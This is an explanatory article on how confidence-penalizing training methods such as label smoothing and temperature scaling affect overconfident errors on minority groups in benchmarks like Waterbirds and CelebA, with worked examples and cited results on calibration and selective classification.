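# Confidence-Penalizing Training and Overconfident Errors on Minority Groups

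## Confident minority-group errors and what reducing them could mean

An image classifier assigns a label to a picture and a probability to that label, called its confidence. People can use this confidence to decide when to step in. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a diagnosis network that passes a case to a doctor when its confidence is low.

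The arrangement fails when the classifier is confident but wrong. Such errors often come from a shortcut, or spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training data but does not define it. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific markers in chest X-rays because the markers correlated with how common pneumonia was at each hospital. Such a detector may confidently miss pneumonia in a patient whose X-ray carries the marker of a hospital where the disease is less common.

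Label smoothing, focal loss, mixup, logit normalization and direct penalties on confident outputs all discourage probabilities near 1, and they usually bring average confidence closer to average accuracy. Their effect on errors that come from a shortcut is less clear. They could lower confidence on those errors in particular, lower confidence everywhere by the same rule, or leave the shortcut errors more confident, relative to other predictions, than they were before.

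### Waterbirds and CelebA

Much of the evidence comes from two image benchmarks. One is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest) from another. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appear on the matching background, so a model can use the background as a shortcut.

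The same researchers turned CelebA, an existing collection of celebrity portraits, into a test of the same kind. The task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and the shortcut is gender. A group is the set of all images that share one label and one value of the shortcut, which gives four groups in each benchmark. *Mind the GAP* (2024), a paper on making classifiers robust across groups, lists their sizes:

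| Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| Non-blond man | 66,874 | 7,535 |
| Blond woman | 22,880 | 2,480 |
| Blond man | 1,387 | 180 |

Waterbirds has 4,795 training images and two minority groups, the landbirds on water and the 56 waterbirds on land. In CelebA, which has 162,770 training images, predicting hair color from gender mainly causes errors on one group, the 1,387 blond men. About 98% of the men are not blond, so being a man is strong evidence against blond hair, but being a woman is not strong evidence for it because three quarters of the women are not blond either.

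Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it performs worst. Sagawa and colleagues measured it for a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, after standard training, which minimizes the average loss on unmodified labels. On Waterbirds, the network's accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group. On CelebA, it was 94.8% on average and 41.1% in the worst group.

These worst-group figures vary widely with the training recipe. Sagawa and colleagues got 21.3% on Waterbirds with a much stronger penalty on large weights, and 6.7% after a single pass through the data. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) used standard training to fit a last layer on top of four fixed networks, including CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. Even with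 these newer networks, worst-group accuracy ranged from 20% to 84% across the two benchmarks. Comparing a confidence-penalized network with an ordinary one therefore means little unless the rest of the recipe is the same.

Small test groups also limit the evidence. The CelebA test set has only 180 blond men, so at 41.1% accuracy, any figure for confidence on errors in this group is based on about 106 images.

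The ResNet-50 with 60.0% worst-group accuracy on new Waterbirds images had classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) examines this gap between training and test accuracy for both a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) explain that a large network can use the shortcut for most images and memorize the few exceptions, which takes less memorizing than learning without the shortcut. In their simulations, larger models did worse on the worst group, and this harm disappeared when they replaced the shortcut with noise.

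A penalty on confident outputs acts on training images. A network that has memorized the exceptions in its training data classifies all 56 images of waterbirds on land correctly, so the penalty has no minority-group errors to act on. It can affect errors on new images only indirectly, through the features the network uses.

### Logits, confidence and calibration

A classifier's last layer produces one score per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results. Confidence is the largest of these probabilities. With two classes only the difference between the two logits matters, and it is convenient to call that difference z "the logit" as well. Confidence is then

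1 / (1 + e^(−|z|)),

which comes to 50% at z = 0, 95.3% at z = 3 and 99.3% at z = 5.

Standard training pushes these numbers up. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the true label. Guo and colleagues point out that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, the loss can still fall if confidence rises further. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they found that a network's test error fell from 29% to 27% during a stretch of training in which its probabilities got worse.

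A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80 of every 100 predictions made with 80% confidence are right. The standard summary of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins of similar confidence, takes the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

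ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. A 110-layer network that Guo and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 had an ECE of 16.5%.

ECE pools all groups, so it can hide miscalibration on a small one. Suppose every prediction in a bin has 95% confidence. Majority-group images make up 96.5% of the bin, and the classifier gets 97% of them right. Minority-group images make up the other 3.5%, and it gets 40% of them right. Accuracy in the bin is then 95%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, although confidence on the minority-group images is 55 points too high.

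*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) gives direct evidence that minority-group errors are often confident. It plots the margins of predictions on five image and text datasets, including Waterbirds and CelebA. A prediction's margin is the model's confidence in it, made negative if the prediction is wrong. The worst-performing groups have disproportionately many predictions with very negative margins, meaning the model is confident but wrong.

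### How bird and background add up

In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) examined how the bird and the background each contribute to a network's logits on Waterbirds. Because the images are composites, they could run one network on the full image, on the bird against plain grey, and on the background alone. The logit for the full image was close to the sum of the other two, a property they call logit additivity. This is an approximation, and they showed it on composite images. CelebA portraits can't be tested the same way because gender can't be separated from the rest of the image.

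The network had also learned what the birds look like. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the ordinary test images and 93.7% when the same birds were shown on a grey background. The second figure is about a point below that of a network trained on evenly mixed backgrounds. So on many of the pictures it got wrong, the bird shifted the logit toward the correct class, but the background shifted it further toward the wrong one.

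Probability theory gives a reason to expect a sum. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses Bayes' theorem to write the probability of a label as a product of three factors, which account for the features that define the label, the shortcut, and how common the label is. Taking the logarithm of the ratio of two labels' probabilities turns the product into a sum in which the shortcut has its own term.

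The Waterbirds counts give the size of that term, assuming the background is independent of the individual bird. The background is water for 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds, a ratio of 19 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 19 is about 2.9. A classifier that reproduced the training distribution exactly would add about 2.9 to the waterbird logit for a water background and subtract about as much for a land background. It would be perfectly calibrated on images drawn like the training set while still using the background as a shortcut. Given a waterbird too blurred to recognize on a land background, it would predict "landbird" with 98% confidence, because 3,498 of the 3,554 training images with a land background show landbirds.

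An example with invented numbers shows how this affects attempts to lower confidence, though it makes the background somewhat stronger than the counts would justify. A positive logit favours the true label. One waterbird contributes 1 to the logit, and the background contributes 4 towards the label it usually goes with. On water the logit is 1 + 4 = 5, and the classifier is right with 99.3% confidence. On land it is 1 − 4 = −3, and the classifier is wrong with 95.3% confidence. A second, much clearer waterbird, also on land, contributes 6. Its logit is 6 − 4 = 2, so the classifier is right with 88.1% confidence, which is lower than its confidence when it misclassified the first bird.

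Now lower the confidence in two different ways:

| | Bird on water | Same bird on land | Clearer bird on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 99.3%, right | 95.3%, wrong | 88.1%, right |
| All contributions halved | 92.4%, right | 81.8%, wrong | 73.1%, right |
| Background cut from 4 to 1.5 | 92.4%, right | 62.2%, wrong | 98.9%, right |

Halving every contribution shrinks them uniformly, which lowers confidence but keeps the images in the same order. Cutting the background's contribution reduces the use of the shortcut. The two changes look identical on the majority image because it shows only the sum of the contributions, which is 2.5 in both cases. Majority images make up about 95% of the training set, and anyone who judged by them could not tell which change had happened.

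The same ambiguity applies to changes that make the model worse. Suppose a training method removed the first bird's contribution and left the background at 2.5. Confidence on the majority image would again be 92.4%, and so would confidence on the error. Both would be lower than before, but the model would now be as confident in the error as in the correct answer, when it had previously been less confident in the error.

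### Three meanings of "reduces overconfidence"

A claim that some method reduces overconfidence on minority-group errors could refer to any of three quantities, and they can move separately.

Most simply, reducing confident errors could mean lowering the model's average confidence on its wrong predictions in the minority group. In the example, halving the contributions lowers confidence from 95.3% to 81.8%.

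Reducing confident errors could also mean narrowing the gap between confidence and accuracy within the group, a measure that includes the group's correct predictions. This gap can narrow even if the remaining errors are just as confident as before. If accuracy in a group rises from 60% to 80% while confidence stays at 90% on both right and wrong answers, the gap falls from 30 points to 10.

The last is rank, the position of the errors relative to correct answers when all predictions are sorted by confidence. Selective classification depends on rank, because the model answers only if its confidence passes a threshold and otherwise abstains. Coverage is the share of examples it answers, and risk is the error rate among them. Lowering the threshold traces out a risk-coverage curve. (Jones and colleagues plot accuracy against coverage, which is the same curve upside down.) If the classifier in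 the example answers only for the two images it is most confident about, it gets one right and one wrong, a risk of 50%. The risk is still 50% after halving, but after the cut to the background, both answers are right.

Temperature scaling shows how much these meanings can differ. Without changing the trained network, it divides every logit by a single number T, the temperature, chosen to minimize cross-entropy on held-out data. The method is crude but works well on average. It reduced the ECE of Guo and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network from 16.5% to 1.3%. The halving in the table is temperature scaling with T = 2. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that raising the temperature of a classifier always raises its uncertainty, and that no other linear transformation of the logits leaves all predicted labels unchanged.

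Any temperature above 1 lowers confidence on minority-group errors and on everything else. It can also narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy within the minority group, since it lowers confidence without changing accuracy. Suppose every waterbird on land had a logit of size 3 and the classifier got 60% of them right. A temperature of about 7.4 would lower confidence to 60% and close the gap. The same temperature would lower confidence to 66% on a majority-group image with a logit of 5, though nearly every answer in that group is right.

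On CelebA, no temperature can make confidence match accuracy for blond men. Confidence in a two-class task cannot go below 50%, and accuracy for this group is 41.1%, so a gap of at least 8.9 points remains.

With two classes, temperature scaling does not change how images rank by confidence, because confidence after scaling is 1 / (1 + e^(−|z|/T)), which increases with |z| whatever the value of T. The threshold can therefore always be shifted so that the classifier answers exactly the same images as before and makes the same errors. Jones and colleagues prove more generally that any increasing transformation of the margins that treats positive and negative values symmetrically leaves the accuracy-coverage curve unchanged.

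The result depends on having only two classes. With three, logits of 4, 3 and −10 give 73% confidence, which is lower than the 79% from logits of 4, 2 and 2. At T = 4 the order reverses, with 55% for the first set and 45% for the second.

The data used to fit the temperature matter too. Mattei and Loureiro show that at the best-fitting T, the average cross-entropy on the held-out data equals the average entropy of the model's temperature-scaled probabilities. This equality holds across the whole set, but individual groups can deviate from it in opposite directions. The Waterbirds validation set has equal numbers of each kind of bird on land and on water, so minority-group errors weigh heavily in the fit. Other held-out sets may have the same skew as the training data. Delzer and Bender found that minority examples in such validation sets were too scarce for reliable tuning. In the extreme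 case where the classifier makes no errors on the held-out set, the best-fitting temperature is zero, and scaling pushes every confidence towards 100%.

Temperature scaling is therefore a useful baseline for methods that penalize confidence during training. If a method lowers confidence on minority-group errors, or narrows the group's gap, by no more than a suitable temperature would, the result is not evidence that the method treats shortcut errors differently from other predictions. A change in the errors' confidence ranking on a two-class task would be evidence. Training with a penalty changes the network's weights, so it can move the errors up or down the ranking, and average confidence and ECE can improve either way.

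## What one confidence threshold does to minority groups

People who use selective classification usually set one confidence threshold for all examples, because they don't know which group a new example belongs to. The threshold's effect on a minority group depends on how confident the classifier is in its right and wrong answers for that group. Networks trained without a confidence penalty are the baseline that a penalty would have to improve on.

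### Abstaining more can lower worst-group accuracy

Jones and colleagues applied a single threshold to standard networks on five datasets, including Waterbirds and CelebA. A third dataset contains chest X-rays, and the task is to detect pleural effusion, or fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, so a network can use tubes and other support devices as a shortcut. Patients who have the fluid but no device are the smallest group, with 5,467 of 112,100 training images. Doctors would most want to find these patients, since some may be undiagnosed. The other two datasets are text. In CivilComments, the task is to spot toxic online comments, and the shortcut is a mention of Christianity, which is associated with non-toxic comments. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and the shortcut is words such as "never",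 which are associated with contradiction.

For two classes, their confidence score is half the log-odds of the predicted label,

c = ½ · ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the ordinary confidence. The score is 0 at 50% confidence, 1 at 88% and 2 at 98%. It ranks examples exactly as p does.

On all five datasets, average accuracy rose as the classifier abstained on more examples, but worst-group accuracy did not rise consistently. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell, so the more confident the network was about an image in the worst group, the more likely it was to be wrong. On Waterbirds, the X-rays and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose over some ranges of coverage (the share of examples answered) and fell over others. On MultiNLI, it rose slowly. When the network answered half the examples instead of all of them, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the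 second worst. The trends were similar when the researchers measured confidence by how much a prediction varied as they randomly switched off parts of the network.

The worst group starts with more errors, so its accuracy might lag even if the threshold treated all groups alike. To check this, Jones and colleagues built a reference that keeps the same total numbers of right and wrong answers as the classifier but picks them at random, ignoring groups. Suppose a threshold removes 20% of all right answers and 60% of all wrong ones. In a group of 100 images with 60% accuracy, the reference would keep 48 of the 60 right answers and 16 of the 40 wrong ones, for an accuracy of 75%. The classifiers did substantially worse than their references on the worst group. The threshold was therefore removing a smaller share of errors from that group than from the others, a larger share of right answers,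 or both.

### Why 50% accuracy is the dividing line

The explanation lies in the distribution of margins, the confidence scores with a minus sign on wrong predictions. A threshold τ removes every prediction with a margin between −τ and τ. Accuracy on the rest is

accuracy(τ) = R(τ) / (R(τ) + W(τ)),

where R(τ) is the share of the group with margins of at least τ and W(τ) is the share with margins of −τ or below. Raising the threshold cuts into both tails. Accuracy rises only if the wrong tail shrinks proportionally faster than the right one.

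Take a group whose margins follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation 1. Among predictions with confidence score c, the odds of being right are the height of the curve at c divided by its height at −c, which comes to e^(2μc). If μ is positive, the classifier is right more than half the time and the odds improve with confidence. If μ is negative, they get worse. Here are two invented groups:

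| Threshold on c | Majority group, μ = 1: answered | Accuracy | Minority group, μ = −0.25: answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 84.1% | 100% | 40.1% |
| 1 | 52.3% | 95.6% | 33.2% | 31.8% |
| 2 | 16.0% | 99.2% | 5.2% | 23.4% |

Predictions for the majority group are perfectly calibrated, because a score of c corresponds to odds of e^(2c) that the prediction is right. In the minority group, predictions made with 98% confidence are right only 27% of the time.

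Jones and colleagues prove the general version for symmetric margin distributions in which the logarithm of the cumulative distribution is concave up to the mean. Bell curves and many other common shapes meet this condition. Raising the threshold never lowers a group's accuracy on the examples the model still answers if its accuracy without abstention is at least 50%, and never improves it otherwise. CelebA fits this result, since its worst group starts below 50%. The worst groups on Waterbirds and the X-rays start above 50%, but the theorem does not cover them because their margins have a longer tail on the wrong side. Their accuracy first rose and then fell as coverage dropped. A tail of very confident errors would produce this pattern, because those errors make up a larger share of the remaining predictions at high thresholds.

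A recent experiment offers a further check. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, took three networks that had learned from images and their captions: OpenAI's CLIP, a CLIP trained on the public LAION collection, and SigLIP. They classified the Waterbirds test images without any further training, by comparing each image with written descriptions. One set of descriptions named only "waterbird" and "landbird", and the other named 200 bird species, which made the classifiers much more accurate. The table gives the highest error rate in any group as the target for overall coverage falls:

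| Model and descriptions | 90% coverage | 80% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, two names | 57.2% | 58.9% | 60.8% |
| LAION CLIP, two names | 73.0% | 76.7% | 78.6% |
| SigLIP, two names | 51.2% | 52.3% | 52.7% |
| OpenAI CLIP, species | 30.6% | 28.1% | 24.0% |
| LAION CLIP, species | 30.0% | 25.7% | 21.4% |
| SigLIP, species | 6.7% | 5.3% | 3.5% |

Abstention raised the worst-group error in the three cases where it was already above 50% and lowered it in the other three. Average error fell in all six. The theorem would predict this pattern, although nobody checked that the margins had the shape it requires.

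In the same experiment, with species descriptions and a target of 80% coverage, the models answered 13 to 22 percentage points less often on the least-answered group than on all images. Sahoo and colleagues linked this uneven confidence to the background by pasting the same birds onto new backgrounds. Switching between land and water changed the margin between the two logits about 1.6 times as much as switching to another background of the same type in the two CLIP models, and about 1.4 times as much in SigLIP. Ranking images by their largest logit instead of this margin cut the coverage gap to between 4 and 6 points but raised average error by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On NICO++, a dataset of everyday objects in six settings, this ranking raised worst-group error by 5.4 to 6.6 points.

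Even a group with more than 50% accuracy will usually do worse than the random reference. A threshold just above zero removes only predictions made with about 50% confidence. Jones and colleagues show that for the worst group to do at least as well as the reference, this threshold must remove at least as large a share of its errors as of the other groups' errors. If the worst group's error rate is 40% and the other groups' is 3%, its predictions must be at least 13 times as concentrated near 50% confidence as theirs. In simulations with mixtures of bell curves, groups rarely met this condition.

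### Training that evens out the groups

If uneven accuracy is the source of the problem, training that evens out accuracy should reduce it. Jones and colleagues tested this with group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, which minimizes the average loss in whichever group currently has the highest loss:

minimize over θ: max over groups g of the average loss in g,

where θ stands for the network's weights. The method needs a group label for every training example, though not for new ones.

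With group DRO, accuracy without abstention was much more similar across groups, and worst-group accuracy rose consistently as the classifier abstained more. It rose about as fast as in the random reference, with small gaps remaining on Waterbirds and the X-rays. The method targets only the training loss, but the margin distributions of the worst group and the whole dataset also became much more alike. Some groups in the text datasets still lost accuracy or gained little at low coverage. On MultiNLI, the researchers found that 17 of the 20 most confident predictions in the two groups where accuracy dropped were on mislabeled examples, so some apparent confident errors are mistakes in the data.

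The two sets of networks differed in more than their use of group DRO. On Waterbirds, the group DRO network also had a weight penalty 10,000 times as strong as the standard network's and a learning rate 100 times lower. The stronger penalty alone does not explain the gain in accuracy, since Sagawa and colleagues got only 21.3% worst-group accuracy from standard training with a strong penalty. But it may have contributed to the change in margins, because smaller weights tend to produce smaller logits.

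### One threshold or one per group

A threshold can also determine how many labels a classifier gives. In conformal prediction, the classifier returns a set of labels instead of one. A simple version scores each candidate label as 1 minus its predicted probability and includes every label that scores at most a threshold q. The user picks q on held-out images so that, say, 90% of the sets contain the true label. Coverage here means the share of sets that contain the true label.

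Octadion and colleagues examined such sets on Waterbirds and CelebA, mainly with a score that sums the label probabilities from the most likely label down to the candidate. They resampled the held-out images so that the shortcut matched the label in 95% of them. On Waterbirds, with standard training on top of CLIP, a shared threshold covered 89% of all images but only 51% of waterbirds on land. Giving each group its own threshold raised worst-group coverage to 85% without changing the model.

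A short derivation shows how the overall figure can hide so large a failure. Let π be the worst group's share of the held-out images, and let F_w and F_o be the coverage of that group and of all other images. The shared threshold makes the weighted average equal to the target:

π · F_w + (1 − π) · F_o = target.

Subtracting F_w from both sides gives the worst group's shortfall:

target − F_w = (1 − π) · (F_o − F_w).

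Waterbirds on land made up 2.5% of the held-out images. With a coverage target of 90% and coverage of 51% on this group (F_w), the shortfall is 39 points, so coverage on the other images (F_o) is 51 + 39/0.975 = 91%. One extra point of coverage on the other images is enough to keep overall coverage at 90%. The group's shortfall can never exceed 1 − π times the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative score distributions, where π is the group's share of the images.

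The researchers compared five ways of training the last layer: standard training, group DRO, retraining on group-balanced data, subsampling to balance the data, and a method that automatically gives more weight to some examples. Within a single setting, worst-group coverage varied between methods by up to 35.8 percentage points under a shared threshold, but by at most 2.4 points with per-group thresholds. The researchers found the same pattern when they retrained the whole network. Group DRO raised a ResNet-50's worst-group coverage on Waterbirds from 57% to 73% under a shared threshold, but with per-group thresholds, coverage was about 86% with or without group DRO.

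Per-group thresholds are set to reach 90% in every group, so the size and unevenness of the shared threshold's failures are more informative. CelebA is a weaker test of what happens to small groups because resampling had made blond men, its worst group under the shared threshold, 47.5% of the held-out images. Their shortfall was also much smaller.

Better coverage also has drawbacks. For the standard CLIP classifier on Waterbirds, the average number of labels per set in the worst group rose from 1.08 to 1.28. Waterbirds has only two classes, so a set of two labels excludes neither. The method also requires each image's background, either known or predicted, though not its true label. With predicted backgrounds, worst-group coverage stayed within 2 points in 30 of 34 combinations of network, dataset and training method.

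None of the five training methods penalizes confidence, so the study does not show how label smoothing or focal loss would affect coverage. The formula implies that when a shared threshold meets its target, a penalty that lowers confidence overall can reduce the worst group's shortfall only if it also brings F_w closer to F_o.

Per-group thresholds help less with selective classification. They can equalize how often the classifier answers in each group, but they cannot change how predictions within a group are ranked by confidence. In a group like the invented minority above, where accuracy falls whenever the threshold rises, the classifier is most accurate when it answers every case.

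### Overconfidence in sparse regions

Most datasets lack the known shortcuts and labelled groups of Waterbirds and CelebA, but researchers can still test whether networks are too confident on unusual examples. Xiong, Deng and colleagues (2023) did this in *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks*, using 504 public networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They measured how far each image lay from its ten nearest neighbours in the network's last layer of features, then compared the 20% of images in the densest regions with the 20% in the sparsest. To isolate the effect of location, they matched images from the two sets that had similar confidence.

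If confidence were equally reliable everywhere, accuracy would be equal in the matched sets. Accuracy differed by a statistically significant amount in over 80% of the networks, and in 72% after correcting for multiple tests. It was generally lower in the sparse regions, a pattern Xiong and colleagues call proximity bias, and more accurate networks tended to have more of this bias. The gap between training and validation accuracy was 31.67 points in sparse regions and 0.6 points in dense ones, which suggests that the networks memorize unusual images and then carry the resulting confidence over to new ones.

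Temperature scaling did not noticeably reduce the bias. A correction that used both confidence and distance to neighbours did.

Distance to neighbours is only a rough measure of group membership. Waterbirds on land may be rare in the training data, but a network that relies on the background could place them in a dense region, among the many landbirds on land. The ImageNet result therefore shows that networks can be too confident on rare kinds of images, but it doesn't show that shortcut errors are the cause.

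Later work tries to make confidence reliable in each neighbourhood. Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, had shown why researchers settle for neighbourhoods or groups: for predictions of a continuous quantity, no finite dataset can confirm that a non-random model is calibrated on every single input. Barbera, Perini and colleagues (2026), in *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance*, instead require predicted probabilities to match the label frequencies among nearby examples, giving closer examples more weight. Their method learns new features along with new logits. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it reduced the average local calibration error by 36% and the largest by about 64%. Whether it helps when a model relies on a shortcut depends on which examples the features place close together.

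### What uniform shrinkage leaves unchanged

If a penalty lowered every confidence by the same increasing function, and the user then reset the threshold to answer the same share of examples, the classifier would accept the same minority-group errors as before. The same is true of temperature scaling on a two-class task. On two-class tasks, this also holds for prediction sets that use the simple score, once the user refits q.

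The outcome is different if the threshold stays at 1. Halving every margin in the invented example then has the same effect as raising the threshold to 2. Accuracy on the answered examples rises from 95.6% to 99.2% in the majority group and falls from 31.8% to 23.4% in the minority group. Accepted errors in the minority group still drop from 22.7% of the group to 4.0%, because the classifier answers for so few members. An evaluation that counted errors above a fixed confidence would show an improvement, although raising the threshold on the original classifier would have produced the same result.

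Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measured how far three networks trained on CIFAR-100 fell short of an ideal ranking that puts all right answers ahead of all wrong ones. Temperature scaling consistently improved the ECE but left this shortfall largely unchanged. It can reorder some examples when there are 100 classes, but the effect was small. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks reduced the shortfall most, because it changed the ranking.

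Penalties during training change what the network learns, so they can change the ranking too, along with the network's accuracy. Rabanser and Papernot point out that focal loss and mixup affect both, which makes the two effects hard to separate. If a penalized network makes fewer errors at a given coverage, it may rank its errors lower, or it may make fewer errors overall.

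## Label smoothing and the ranking of right and wrong answers

Label smoothing discourages confident outputs by changing the labels. An ordinary label puts probability 1 on the true class and 0 on every other class. Label smoothing takes a share a of that probability and spreads it evenly over all K classes, including the true one. With two classes and a = 0.1, the label "waterbird" becomes 95% waterbird and 5% landbird. The loss is cross-entropy against the softened label:

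loss = −Σ_k [(1 − a) · y_k + a/K] · ln p_k,

where y_k is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and p_k is the network's probability for class k.

With two classes and a = 0.1, the loss on a correctly classified image is lowest at 95% confidence, a logit of about 2.9, and rises above that, so training pushes a logit of 5 back down. Label smoothing usually improves calibration. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) reports an ECE of 3.5% for an image classifier with a = 0.1, lower than the same network's ECE with ordinary labels and no temperature scaling.

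### Why a perfect fit would change nothing

Some images are ambiguous, so suppose that images like a given one carry label k with true probability π_k. Averaged over those labels, the loss is lowest when the network outputs

p_k = (1 − a) · π_k + a/K.

For two classes and a = 0.1, this is 0.9 · π_k + 0.05. A true probability of 100% becomes 95%, 90% becomes 86%, 70% becomes 68%, and 50% stays at 50%.

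The formula is a straight line with a positive slope, so it never changes which of two images has the higher confidence. In the three invented bird pictures from earlier, the error still ranks between the two right answers. Confidence falls from 99.3% to 94.4% for the bird on water, from 95.3% to 90.7% for the same bird misclassified on land, and from 88.1% to 84.3% for the clearer bird on land.

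If networks fitted their data perfectly, then, label smoothing would only shrink confidence uniformly. Real networks behave differently.

### Separating right answers from wrong ones

In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) asked whether methods that improve calibration also help users catch errors. They trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a ResNet-18 on ImageNet. Besides standard training, they tried label smoothing, mixup (which blends pairs of images and their labels), focal loss (which gives less weight to images the network already classifies well) and two other methods. They confirmed that calibration improved. For example, focal loss cut the ECE of a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 from 4.1% to 1.6%.

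They measured ranking with the AUROC, among other metrics. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. At 50%, confidence carries no information about correctness, and at 100%, every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. Uniform shrinkage does not change the AUROC. The table gives the AUROC for three of the networks. The temperature-scaling figures come from an extended study by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, which fitted the temperature on held-out data.

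| Method | CIFAR-10: ResNet-110 | WideResNet | DenseNet | CIFAR-100: ResNet-110 | WideResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 90.8% | 93.2% | 92.9% | 85.0% | 87.8% | 86.5% |
| Temperature scaling | 89.2% | 92.3% | 91.1% | 84.7% | 87.6% | 85.8% |
| Focal loss | 90.7% | 91.9% | 92.3% | 84.2% | 86.9% | 85.6% |
| Mixup | 86.9% | 91.2% | 91.2% | 84.0% | 87.5% | 86.3% |
| Label smoothing | 81.9% | 85.3% | 84.5% | 82.9% | 86.8% | 85.3% |

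Label smoothing has the lowest AUROC in every column. It lowered AUROC by 8 to 9 points on CIFAR-10 and 1 to 2 points on CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling, which can reorder images when there are more than two classes, lowered it by less than 2 points everywhere. Label smoothing therefore changed the ranking in a way that temperature scaling does not. On ImageNet, the ranking was also worse with the calibration methods than with standard training.

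Lower accuracy does not explain the result. When the 2024 study repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with a WideResNet, accuracy was 95.9% both with and without label smoothing, but with smoothing the AUROC fell from 93.1% to 83.6%. The error rate among accepted images, averaged over all levels of coverage, rose from 0.48% to 1.72%.

Most of the loss in AUROC came from confident errors. For the ResNet-110 in the table, a threshold that accepted 95% of the right answers on CIFAR-10 also accepted about 45% of the wrong ones, with or without label smoothing. The other 55% of the errors ranked below at least 95% of the right answers in both cases, so changes in their ranking can account for at most 2.8 of the 8.9 points lost. The remaining 6 points or more must come from errors above the threshold, which outrank many more right answers after label smoothing. Label smoothing would therefore mean more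 errors for someone who accepts only the most confident predictions, but would make little difference to someone who accepts nearly all of them.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the worse ranking under label smoothing to underconfidence on right answers. With label smoothing, overall expected calibration error (ECE) improved, but ECE on the right answers alone got worse, and the confidence of right and wrong answers overlapped more. Underconfidence cannot fully explain the worse ranking, because shrinking all confidences uniformly would also lower confidence on right answers without changing the ranking.

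They also suggest a more promising explanation, that the penalties erase information about how hard each image is. With ordinary labels, a two-class network might reach a logit of 8 on an easy training image and 3 on a hard one. With a = 0.1, the loss is lowest at a logit of 2.9 for both. If this carries over to new images, the network will give easy and hard ones similar confidence.

The 2024 study connects the problem to a standard decomposition of a classifier's expected loss:

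expected loss = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss.

Calibration loss measures the gap between confidence and accuracy at each confidence level. Grouping loss measures how much the true probabilities vary among images that get the same confidence. Irreducible loss comes from ambiguity in the images. The earlier bin of predictions with 95% confidence adds no calibration loss because its overall accuracy is also 95%, but it adds grouping loss because its accuracy is much lower on minority-group images. Label smoothing improved calibration in the ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-10 but increased the grouping loss.

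Calibration can improve without worsening the ranking of right and wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues combined two methods that look for "flat" solutions, meaning network weights that still work well after small changes. On CIFAR-10, this raised the ResNet-110's AUROC to 93.8% and cut its ECE to 0.5%. Confidence fell on the errors but stayed high on the right answers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that confident errors often come from spurious correlations and that flat solutions rely on these less, but CIFAR-10 has no labelled spurious correlations to test this on.

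### Photographs, street scenes and two-class tasks

Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, tested whether the problem holds more widely and looked for its cause. They trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet. On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, they trained a network that assigns a class such as "road" or "sidewalk" to every pixel. They changed only a, the strength of label smoothing, between runs. They left out mixup, which many training recipes combine with label smoothing, because it also changes the labels.

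At full coverage, label smoothing could slightly reduce the error rate. As coverage fell, the smoothed networks soon did worse than those trained on ordinary labels, and stronger smoothing made them worse still. The difference was greatest when few errors were allowed. When at most 1% of accepted answers on ImageNet could be wrong, the smoothed networks could answer for almost none of the photographs.

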